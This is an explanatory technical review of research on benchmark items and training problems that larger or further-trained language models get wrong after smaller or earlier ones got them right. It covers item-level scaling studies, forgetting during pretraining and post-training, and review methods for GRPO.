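The bound for BASE to LARGE is 1.2%. The other pairs are mostly in between, such as MINI to SMALL at 2.3% and SMALL to LARGE at 3.3%. Wider gaps in size generally produce more decaying items as well as more improving ones.

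Choosing the best threshold after seeing the data inflates the bounds slightly. Zhong and colleagues resampled their models and estimated this inflation at about 10% of the bound for MINI to LARGE and 15% for BASE to LARGE. Correcting for it would leave bounds of about 3.6% and 1.0%.

However, the bounds rise with the number of seeds. For MINI to LARGE, the bound was 1.9% with two pretrained models per size, 3.1% with six and 4.0% with ten. It shows no sign of levelling off, so the true share is probably higher.

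The more usual approach is to run Fisher's exact test on each item and then limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items, as Xu and Wu did. With ten models per size, this found that only 1.9% of items got worse from MINI to LARGE, and none from BASE to LARGE. With two models per size, it cannot flag any item, because even if both small models get an item right and both large ones get it wrong, that split would occur by chance one time in six. Mixing the sizes avoids this problem by counting decaying items collectively, so a developer who needs a list of items to fix still has to test each one.

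On the other two tasks, treating all 50 models as independent gives a decaying share of 3.6% for QQP and 2.0% for SST-2. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 2.0 points, so the decaying share was about as large as the gain. The two are not directly comparable, though, because an item whose accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6 counts as one whole decaying item but reduces the expected number of correct answers by only 0.1.

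### Wrong labels explain only part of the decay

Some items may appear to decay only because their reference labels are wrong. To estimate how often this happened, the study's first author judged 100 items per task without knowing which were decaying and which were controls from the rest of the data. The decaying items were extreme cases with an observed accuracy drop of at least 0.9, meaning that nearly all MINI models got them right and nearly all LARGE models got them wrong.

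| Items | Label correct | Defensible | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, decaying | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI, control | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP, decaying | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP, control | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2, decaying | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2, control | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Bad and doubtful labels are clearly more common among decaying items, but most of these items are labelled correctly. In one correctly labelled item, "Cannot be done" follows from "Impossible". In another, it follows that a man who slowed "stopped moving so quickly". The LARGE models got both items wrong almost every time.

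This extreme group is 0.91% of MNLI, and about 66% of its items have clearly correct labels, so about 0.6% of the dataset consists of correctly labelled items that a smaller model almost always gets right and LARGE almost always gets wrong. Chance would produce practically none. The 66% is based on only about 50 items, so it could easily be off by ten points or more. A second author repeated the label check and got the same qualitative result. Neither author found a pattern in the correctly labelled items that would explain why LARGE fails on them.

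### Gains and losses tend to continue

Zhong and colleagues also examined whether items that improve from MINI to MEDIUM tend to improve again from MEDIUM to LARGE. Over all MNLI items, the correlation between the two changes was zero. This is partly because an item that MEDIUM always gets right cannot improve further. When they split the items into ten groups by MEDIUM's success rate, the correlation was positive in every group, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. It was higher, up to 0.40, for three sizes closer together (SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE).

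Chance errors would make the correlation negative. If the MEDIUM models happen to do too well on an item, the first change looks too large and the second too small. The positive correlation, which the paper calls momentum, is therefore probably real.

The two-parameter logistic model predicts momentum if items have different slopes. Among items equally hard for MEDIUM, those with steeper slopes are harder for MINI and easier for LARGE, so they improve more at both steps. An item with a negative slope gets worse at both, so some decaying items may decline steadily as models grow instead of dipping and recovering. But the correlations are weak, and an item's change at one step is a poor predictor of its change at the next.

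### Twenty answers from each of six Qwen3 models

BERT-LARGE has about 340 million parameters and chooses among a few fixed labels. The most detailed recent data on larger models that write out their answers come from *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, collecting 20 answers per item from each model at a temperature of 0.7 with extended reasoning turned off. They wanted to find items that benchmark designers should review, but their results also show how often the probability of success falls as models improve.

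They ordered the models by accuracy on each benchmark. This order mostly matches the order by size, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 8-billion one, and the 14-billion model beat the 32-billion one by 0.02 points.

The test for each item has four steps:

1. Count each model's correct answers out of 20.
2. Find the closest sequence that never falls, a procedure called isotonic regression. Wherever a model scores lower than the one before it, pool the two and give both their average. Repeat until no falls remain.
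3. Calculate how much worse the never-falling sequence explains the counts than the observed shares do.
4. Compare the result with simulated items whose success probability never falls.

The table shows step 2 for an invented item with four models and for two real questions with six.

| Item | Correct out of 20 | Never-falling fit | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4, 12, 10, 18 | 4, 11, 11, 18 | 0.40 |
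| Genre of *My Family* | 0, 0, 0, 17, 0, 18 | 0, 0, 0, 8.5, 8.5, 18 | 37.64 |
| Largest cocoa producer | 19, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 8.2 for all six | 126.63 |

For the invented item, pooling 12 and 10 replaces both with 11, and no falls remain. The cocoa question takes several rounds. Pooling 20 and 10 gives 15, which is below the first model's 19, so all three values become 16.3, their average. That is still above the zeros that follow, so the final value for all six models is 49/6, or about 8.2.

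*D* is the likelihood-ratio statistic for step 3. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the counts under the observed shares and under the fit. For the *My Family* question, only the fourth and fifth models matter, because the fit leaves the others unchanged. With their own shares of 17/20 and 0/20, the log-likelihood is

17 ln(0.85) + 3 ln(0.15) = −8.45

The fifth model adds nothing, since a success probability of zero predicts its 20 failures with certainty. Pooling gives both models a share of 17/40, or 0.425, and the log-likelihood becomes

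17 ln(0.425) + 23 ln(0.575) = −27.27

Doubling the difference gives 37.64, which means the counts are about 150 million times as likely under the observed shares as under the best never-falling sequence. For the invented item, the factor is only 1.2.

How large *D* gets by chance depends on the item's true success probabilities, which are unknown. Hu and colleagues therefore simulated 217 never-falling sequences of these probabilities 200,000 times each. They flagged an item only if, for every sequence, at most 5% of the simulations gave a *D* at least as large as the item's.

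### The share of items with a detectable fall

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with six Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) and with a set of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek-distilled models (1 to 32 billion). GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and PopQA and TriviaQA contain short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families | Qwen3, allowing for chance |
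|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.25% | 48.21% | 57.59% | at least 54% |
| MMLU | 31.80% | 26.78% | 31.04% | at least 28% |
| TriviaQA | 25.28% | 25.82% | 36.96% | at least 21% |
| PopQA | 20.04% | 20.34% | 27.48% | at least 16% |
| GSM8K | 8.87% | 3.79% | 28.13% | at least 4% |
| MATH | 8.18% | 4.25% | 7.27% | at least 3% |

The last column uses the same reasoning as the mixed baseline for BERT. Let *d* be the share of items that are not monotone. If the test flags at most 5% of monotone items, the flag rate can be at most *d* + 0.05 × (1 − *d*), so *d* is at least (flag rate − 0.05) / 0.95. For Qwen2.5, the flag rates on GSM8K and MATH are below 5%, so chance could explain them. On the other four benchmarks, chance cannot explain most of the flags in any of the three sets of models.

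The 5% limit is approximate. It holds for the simulated sequences but may not hold for every possible sequence. It also assumes that the order of the models is known in advance, whereas Hu and colleagues derived the order from the same data, in which two of the Qwen3 models tied at 95.98% on GSM8K.

The rates also depend on how many answers the test has from each model, and more answers would reveal smaller falls in performance. When Hu and colleagues used 15 answers per model instead of 20, the decision to flag or not stayed the same for 98.3% of GSM8K items but only 89.8% of GPQA items. With five answers, it stayed the same for 64.8% of GPQA items.

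Accuracy on an item can fall only if at least one model sometimes gets it right. On PopQA, the best Qwen3 model scored only 28%, so accuracy on many questions could fall little or not at all. The flag rate therefore depends partly on how well a benchmark's difficulty suits the models.

### Falls with other causes than size

Hu and colleagues present one flagged item from each of six benchmarks, and all six have a fault in the question, the options or the scoring. One GSM8K problem asks how many reports someone staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. at 30 every 15 minutes. The three largest models answered 1,800 every time, which is right, but the answer key has 360 because its author used three hours instead of fifteen. In the cocoa question, only Ghana is scored as correct, while the larger models name Ivory Coast, which is the right answer. One MMLU question lists "irrelevant conclusion" and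 its Latin name, *ignoratio elenchi*, as separate options, but only the first is scored as correct.

They chose these six items as illustrations, so the six don't show how common such faults are among the flagged items. Audits of other models suggest that a minority of such items are faulty. In the BERT study, 9% to 10% of the extreme decaying items had wrong labels. Saxena and colleagues had three people check 127 questions that a smaller image-and-text model got right and a larger one got wrong. By majority vote, 84.3% were genuine errors by the larger model and 15.7% had bad or ambiguous annotations. GPT-5.4 found such problems in only 2.6% of a larger sample, which is a reason not to leave this kind of audit to a model. These figures may not apply to Qwen3, because the share of faulty items varies between benchmarks.

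Another possible cause of GPQA's high rate is that weak models favour particular option letters. Its questions have four options, and the two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29.0% and 29.7%, barely better than guessing. If a weak model guesses evenly, it gets about five of 20 answers right on every question, and a better model rarely falls far below that. But a weak model that always picks A gets 20 out of 20 on a quarter of the questions and zero on the rest. If the next model always picks B, the score drops from 20 to zero on every question whose answer is A. Two models with such preferences could make the test flag a quarter of the benchmark without any loss of knowledge.

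Hu and colleagues do not report how often each model chose each letter, so this remains possible. Their GPQA answer keys were specific to each run, which suggests that the order of the options differed between runs. If so, even two models that favoured the same letter would be right on different questions. Shuffling the options before each of the 20 answers would remove the effect, because a fixed preference for one letter would then give the same results as uniform random guessing.

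The effect of the training seed is the hardest to rule out, because there is only one checkpoint of each size. About 5% of MNLI items go from right to wrong between two BERT BASE models with different seeds. A fine-tuned classifier gives the same answer every time, so these items would score 20 with the first model and zero with the second, and the test would flag them even though the models are the same size. It would flag more items across six such models in a row. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for Qwen3.

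Differences between model families add to the rate in the mixed set. The share of GSM8K items flagged was 28.13% for the mixed set and 3.79% for Qwen2.5, although accuracy rose along most of both series. Models from different developers have different strengths, so a more accurate model from one developer can easily fail an item that a less accurate model from another gets right.

### Why the 2021 and 2026 figures are not comparable

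The Qwen3 rates are much higher than the BERT bounds, but the two studies measured different things.

| | Zhong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fine-tuned classifiers, up to about 340 million parameters | Language models, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters |
| What they repeated | Training, with ten pretraining seeds per size | Answering, 20 times per model |
| What counts | Lower success at the larger of two sizes | A fall anywhere among six models |
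| Chance | Subtracted | Up to 5% of monotone items still flagged |
| Result | At least 1% to 4% of MNLI items | 8% to 56% of items, by benchmark |

Most of these differences raise the Qwen3 rates. An item that dips at the third model and fully recovers by the sixth counts as a fall for Qwen3, but comparing only the smallest and largest models would miss it. The Qwen3 rates also include falls specific to one checkpoint, which averaging over seeds would remove. So the higher rates are not evidence that decaying items have become more common since 2021. A direct comparison would need several independently trained models of each size, all answering the same items repeatedly.

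The BERT study's average over seeds shows how scaling up a training recipe affects an item, though only for small models and simple tasks. The 20 answers are good evidence for choosing between two particular Qwen3 checkpoints, once the faulty items are removed.

### Studies with a single answer per item

Several larger datasets cover more models but have only one answer from each model per item, so their counts include answers that flipped by chance. *JE-IRT* (2025) tests whether models can be ranked in a strict order, in which each model solves everything that weaker ones solve and more. In many pairs of models, the stronger one routinely missed questions that the weaker one got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) plots curves for MMLU questions and shows two on which some models with good overall scores did worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse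 Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of benchmark problems.

Saxena and colleagues compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family, one question category at a time. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons. In 375 of them (3.6%), the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. Those 375 cases include 4,342 different questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of all questions. This percentage doesn't show how common decaying items are, because it leaves out flips in all the other comparisons but counts a question if any one of many pairs of models flipped on it, and it comes only from cases in which the smaller model did well.

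In their data, the smallest model in a family beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 category comparisons (1.4%). For BERT, however, a wider gap in size generally meant more decaying items. These findings are compatible because a large increase in size can make more individual items worse and still improve almost every category through larger gains on other items.

When accuracy in a category falls as models get larger, it also often rises again at a larger size. On questions about the mechanics of materials, four of the eight models in the InternVL3.5 family scored 48.3% (2 billion parameters), 31.0% (8 billion), 62.1% (38 billion) and 27.6% (241 billion). These percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 questions, so chance may explain some of the swings.

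*Zipbench* (2026) concludes that stronger models solve everything weaker ones do and more, "up to noise". It ranks the questions in four benchmarks by difficulty and plots the success rate of 20 language models on each question. Every model does well on easy questions, then its success rate drops around some level of difficulty and stays low. For stronger models, the drop occurs at a higher difficulty.

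However, these curves average over questions of similar difficulty. If 5% of the questions at some difficulty were decaying items, the average there would hardly change. The plots support using a single ability score to predict how a model will do on a group of similar questions, but they can't show that each question in the group is monotone.

### Loss on single tokens

Measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct continuation of a text avoids the noise of sampled answers. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rises when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The loss can be calculated exactly for a given checkpoint and shows changes too small to alter an answer, but it still varies between models trained with different seeds.

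Researchers first measured the loss on individual tokens across model sizes on a large scale with Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) records these losses for each size. The average loss falls smoothly as size increases, but the loss falls abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others.

*Paloma* (2023) groups tokens by word and finds words on which the 7-billion-parameter Pythia model does worse than the 1-billion-parameter one. On "Boat" in one collection of web text, the smaller model was better from the start of training. On "schedule" in another collection, the smaller model's loss stayed level while the larger one's rose. On "BR", the smaller model improved during training while the larger one got worse. Each result averages over many occurrences of a word, so a few odd sentences are unlikely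 to explain the difference, but there was only one training run per model size.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of this kind, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set as model size grew. They did the same over training time for a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a typical token, the loss stays high, drops within a short interval and then levels off. Across runs with different seeds, the loss on the example tokens dropped at about the same point in training. The average loss falls smoothly because the drops happen at different points for different tokens.

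Wang and colleagues allowed the curves they fitted over training time to rise as well as fall, because the loss on some tokens goes up in a way that resembles forgetting. They do not say how many tokens do this, and the average curve doesn't reveal the number, since a small share of rising tokens would barely affect its shape. But they have published the loss curves of one million tokens during training, so other researchers could count how many rise. A similar count across model sizes would need several seeds per size to separate the effect of size from that of retraining.

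## Questions lost during pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so a larger model does worse on some items because of its random seed. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, a design and usually a dataset, and differ only in how long they have trained. Comparing them shows whether further training can make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly, including test questions it never trains on.

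### Test images that a network gets right and then wrong

Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, compared the checkpoints of image networks with the finished networks. For a checkpoint saved after epoch *e*, the forget fraction *F* is the share of all test images that the checkpoint classifies correctly and the finished network misclassifies. *L* is the share for which the reverse is true. Then

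final accuracy = accuracy at epoch *e* + *L* − *F*

This is the identity for positive and negative flips, with the checkpoint as the old model and the finished network as the new one. If *F* is larger than *L*, the network has overfitted in the ordinary sense, because its test accuracy has fallen since epoch *e*. If *L* is larger, accuracy has risen, but *F* can still be well above zero, which Stern and Weinshall call local overfitting.

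In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. All of them came to misclassify some test images they had earlier classified correctly, even when test accuracy never fell. The share of images lost this way, called the forget fraction, was larger in conditions where theory predicts more overfitting. It was much higher when a ResNet-18 had only 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, and on ImageNet it rose with size across three ConvNeXt networks that had about the same accuracy.

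Some of these losses could be due to chance. Stern and Weinshall argue against this because many images that the finished network got wrong had been classified correctly for much of the training. But an image on the boundary between two classes, with an even chance of being classified correctly at each epoch, would also be right about half the time and could easily be wrong at the end. They also found that many images were classified correctly for the last time within the same span of epochs. If images switched between right and wrong at random at a steady rate, most of these last correct answers would come just before the end of training, so an earlier cluster suggests a real change. However, training schedules usually shrink the weight updates as a run goes on, which could also stop the switching and leave some images wrong. Repeating the run with several seeds would show whether the same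 images are lost each time.

The same analysis also covers double descent. When many training labels were wrong, test accuracy rose, fell while the network memorised those labels, and then rose again. The second rise came largely from different images. Most of the images the network gained in that rise had been misclassified before the dip, and it never regained many of those it lost during the dip.

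Stern and Weinshall also tried to recover lost answers by averaging the finished network's predictions with those of earlier checkpoints, starting from the one with the highest forget fraction. Accuracy rose from 64.95% to 66.98% for a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, but only from 75.74% to 75.88% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These gains are weak evidence of forgetting, because averaging several networks tends to raise accuracy anyway. Averaging checkpoints taken at fixed intervals did almost as well on TinyImageNet (66.54%). In the later paper, averaging independently trained networks worked better than averaging checkpoints when the labels were clean, though it requires several training runs instead of one.

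### Tokens that become harder to predict

Pretraining gives a language model its general knowledge by having it predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) pretrained five models of 124 million parameters, each with a different seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured how well each one predicted one million tokens of unseen text.

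They measured surprisal, the loss on a token in bits. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal over training and defined the token's forgettability as the sum of all the rises along the curve. For example, if surprisal falls from 16 bits to 4, rises to 7 and then falls to 5, forgettability is 3 bits.

Largely the same tokens were forgotten in all five runs, with an average correlation of 0.79 between the runs' forgettability scores. A token's curve in one run was also typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Random differences between runs can't explain this similarity, so most of the forgetting must come from the tokens themselves and from how such models learn. Frequent tokens were less likely to be forgotten than rare ones.

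The runs also went through the same stages. Their predictions first matched the overall frequency of each token, at around step 1,000, and then the frequencies of pairs and longer sequences. Rises between stages would occur in every run.

Forgettability includes rises in surprisal that later reverse, so it doesn't measure how many tokens the finished model predicts worse than an earlier checkpoint did. Its correlation with final surprisal was 0.62, so some tokens could have been forgotten for a while and still ended up well predicted. A rise in surprisal also may not change which token the model assigns the highest probability.

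Counting the correct answers a model loses during pretraining requires testing it on the same questions at many checkpoints. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested six language models this way, using six benchmarks and 61 to 94 checkpoints per model, and collected over 13 million results on individual questions. It did so to compare ways of testing models during pretraining, but the same kind of data could show how many correct answers a model loses and whether it recovers them.

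### Temporal forgetting

After pretraining, developers train language models further, which they call post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, studied which questions models lose during both kinds of training. They used three scores, all of them shares of all the questions in a benchmark:

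- **Lost score:** the original model is right and the fine-tuned model is wrong.
- **Ever-correct score:** at least one checkpoint from the fine-tuning run is right.
- **Temporal forgetting score:** at least one checkpoint is right but the final one is wrong. This equals the ever-correct score minus final accuracy.

The lost score is the negative flip rate, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Li and colleagues calculated it for 13 published reasoning models, using greedy decoding, on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. Training raised OpenR1-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 42.5% to 56.6%, for example, but the model lost 9.2% of the questions, so it must have gained 23.3%. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the models' lost scores ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%. The model with the highest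 score became less accurate on all three benchmarks, so its losses were not hidden by a better average.

The lost scores on GPQA are also about what guessing would produce. Three of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had an accuracy of 35.4%. If that model guessed evenly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would get about 16.2% of the questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even without fine-tuning. The three fine-tuned models lost 15.7%, 16.7% and 17.2%.

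Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems. They used SFT and, separately, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewards correct final answers. To follow questions through training, they saved eight checkpoints per run and collected one greedy answer per question from each checkpoint. Each cell gives the ever-correct score and then the temporal forgetting score, in percent. Final accuracy is the first score minus the second.

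| Model and training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 58.7 / 19.0 | 89.6 / 15.8 | 74.7 / 40.9 |
| 7B, SFT | 55.8 / 15.7 | 86.6 / 16.8 | 81.4 / 56.1 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 36.1 / 17.3 | 73.0 / 17.4 | 72.3 / 45.5 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 26.0 / 15.0 | 66.0 / 29.8 | 65.1 / 52.0 |
| Math-7B, GRPO | 57.3 / 16.3 | 86.2 / 6.4 | 71.7 / 38.9 |
| Math-7B, SFT | 62.9 / 19.0 | 90.4 / 14.2 | 79.8 / 49.0 |

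The abstract reports that "6.4% to 56.1% of final errors" were once solved correctly. These figures are the lowest and highest temporal forgetting scores in the table, which are shares of all questions, not of final errors. Dividing each score by the final error rate gives 17% to 75% of final errors.

The GPQA column is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model that never knew the answers can still get a high temporal forgetting score. A model that guesses at random among four options gets a question wrong at all eight checkpoints with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Its ever-correct score would therefore be about 90%, higher than that of any trained model. Its final accuracy would be 25%, so its temporal forgetting score would be about 65%.

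The mathematics problems require the model to write out an answer, so lucky guesses are rare. But greedy answers can still flip when a model gives a right and a wrong solution nearly equal probability. Suppose a question has a 20% chance of being right at every checkpoint, independently. The chance that it is right at least once in the first seven and wrong at the eighth is (1 − 0.8⁷) × 0.8, or 63%. If 30% of OlympiadBench consisted of such questions and no other answers changed, the temporal forgetting score would be 19%, the highest in that column. The result also depends on how many checkpoints are saved, because saving more can only raise the ever-correct score.

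### Sampling from several checkpoints

Li and colleagues also tested whether earlier checkpoints could supply answers that the final one no longer gives. Their method, temporal sampling, divides a fixed number of attempts among the most recent checkpoints. If checkpoint *j* solves a problem with probability *r*ⱼ and makes *k*ⱼ attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *r*₂)^*k*₂ × …

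Suppose the final checkpoint never solves a problem, but one earlier checkpoint solves it 20% of the time. All 64 attempts by the final checkpoint would fail, while splitting them evenly among eight checkpoints, including the earlier one, would give at least a 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, chance of success.

On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, spreading 64 attempts over eight checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO added more than 19 percentage points to the share of problems solved at least once. The gain was 13 points on AMC, an easier competition, and 4 points on the 2025 AIME.

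This is better evidence of real losses than the greedy answers are. If each problem had the same success probability at every checkpoint, spreading the attempts would make no difference on average. The gains therefore imply that earlier checkpoints can sometimes solve problems that the final one almost never solves. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 19 points is about six problems and 4 points is about one. All of these results also come from one training run.

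Finding a correct answer among 64 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Choosing the most common answer doesn't require checking each one, and with this approach temporal sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from about 13% to 21%. The method requires storing several checkpoints, but it also worked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes each checkpoint much smaller by training only a small set of added weights.

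### Losses at different stages of post-training

Harmon and colleagues compared a wider range of published models, nearly 30 in all, with the versions their developers had trained them from, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, reasoned in writing before choosing an option. The researchers call the negative flip rate "forgetting" and the positive flip rate "backward transfer", and adjust both for guessing.

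The adjustment uses the know-or-guess model, in which there is one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong ones. With accuracy *a*, lucky answers therefore make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the test. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate how much forgetting is due to chance:

chance forgetting = (1 − *a* before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* after)

They give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%, and report that the adjusted figure is about 6%. Their formula gives 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, so the adjusted figure should be 8%. (Raw forgetting would also be 10% only if the model gained no new answers. Otherwise it would be higher.)

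If a model has 80% accuracy and doesn't change, guessing would still turn 5% of its answers from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points for this, so it would count the other 3.7 points as true forgetting.

The table gives the adjusted rates by type of training, as shares of all questions. Rows that cover several models show the range.

| Training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
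|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
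| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | Seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

A base model has had only pretraining, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests. Most training stages turned several percent of the answers from right to wrong. Further pretraining on code or mathematics lost more correct answers on these general tests than it gained, while instruction tuning of the ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama models gained slightly more than it lost. Reasoning training from a base model usually produced a larger net gain, especially in mathematics. For the DeepSeek-R1 distillation based on Llama 8B, 35.0% of the mathematics questions went from wrong to right and 3.3% went from right to wrong. These reasoning results exclude Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had 21.4% forgetting, largely because it often ignored the instructions in the prompt.

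Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. Forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 6.7% for the 32-billion one. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the wide range in forgetting among models trained on large reasoning datasets. OpenMath2 forgot the most, losing 28.8% of all questions, more than half of those they estimate it had known. Some of these losses come from answers in the wrong format.

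They also report unusually high forgetting in a category called "culture", where it reached 25.3% when Llama 3.1 was instruction-tuned. That category has only two tasks, judging whether sentences about sports are plausible and recommending films, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about cultural knowledge.

INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of how much of the forgetting is noise, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it. Its adjusted forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%, about what one would expect from testing the same model twice. The rates of 5% or more for other large models are well above that. Smaller models are less accurate and their results are probably noisier, so their rates are harder to interpret without a second run of the original model.

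Averaging the weights of the original and the further-trained model did not reliably prevent forgetting, and in one case the merged model often repeated words without giving an answer. A more promising approach is to keep training on old material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate a sample of such material from only the marker that opens a text. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for changing its predictions on this sample. When they taught a small Llama model a language for describing computer hardware, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its average score on three general benchmarks. The penalty worked less well for small models that had trained on a great deal of text, which have little spare capacity. The study measured only averages, so it does not show how many individual questions the penalty protects.

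### Why a solved problem gets no protection under GRPO

During supervised training, an example usually has some effect on the weights even when the model gets it right, because the model can still become more confident. GRPO works differently. It trains the model on each problem as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to the problem, for example eight.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
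3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Change the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If six of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Other problems in the batch still change the weights, which can make the model less reliable on the solved problem. That problem doesn't affect training again until the model returns to it and gets at least one answer wrong.

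In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a problem mastered when all sampled answers are correct, and call the movement of problems into and out of this group correct-set turnover. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, on difficult problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on a separate validation set levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of validation problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

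That rise alone doesn't show that the model was losing ability. Like the ever-correct score, the set of problems solved at least once can only grow, and lucky answers add to it. If accuracy stays level while this set grows, the number of "lost" problems has to rise by the same amount.

They also rechecked mastered training problems later in a run. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the eight new answers were no longer all correct. Some problems were reviewed more than once, so the 21% is not a share of distinct problems.

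Chance could produce the same figure. If the model had a constant 0.97 probability of solving each mastered problem, at least one of eight new answers would be wrong 22% of the time (1 − 0.97⁸). Regression to the mean would add failures, because some problems that the model solves less reliably also pass the first check by luck.

### What happens when review comes later

Qin and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They continued training from the same checkpoint with the same set of mastered problems, reviewing the problems either immediately or after a delay. They then measured the share of problems for which all 16 answers were correct. With a 20-step delay, this share was lower than with immediate review during most of the wait, and it improved once review began. Across delays of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, the gap was larger for longer delays.

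Both versions of the run used the same problems, so any luck in the selection affected them equally, and regression to the mean can't explain the gap. The experiment shows that reviewing mastered problems makes the model more reliable on them than not reviewing them. It doesn't show that success probabilities fall without review, because the gap would also appear if review raised them and they otherwise stayed constant.

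A test by Qin and colleagues could provide more direct evidence. They gave 700 validation problems to the original model and the trained ones, and collected 64 answers per problem from each. The last two columns show the share of problems on which a trained model had a lower success rate than the original. ReMind is their review method.

| Original success rate | Problems | Average after GRPO | Lower after GRPO | Lower after GRPO with ReMind |
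|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 10.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 0 to 10% | 137 | 44.3% | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 30–50% | 55 | 69.9% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 83.5% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 85.9% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| 90–100% | 87 | 97.8% | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| **All** | **700** | **48.6%** | **13.0%** | **10.0%** |

The original model's average was 26.9%, so GRPO raised it by nearly 22 points. The original model never solved 240 of the problems, so results on those could not get worse. Among the rest, the success rate fell on about 20% after ordinary GRPO and on about 15% with ReMind.

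These shares count every fall, even one fewer correct answer out of 64, and a problem whose success probability hasn't changed will look worse by chance almost half the time. With 64 answers per model, a separate test on each problem could detect drops of about 20 points or more, as Xu and Wu's tests did with 50 answers. Without such tests, we can't tell from the table how many of the falls are real.

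### Training with regular review

ReMind adds a queue of mastered problems to GRPO:

1. When the model gets all eight answers to a new problem right, add the problem to the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. At every fifth training step, replace up to a tenth of the new problems in the batch with problems from the front of the queue, and sample new answers to them.
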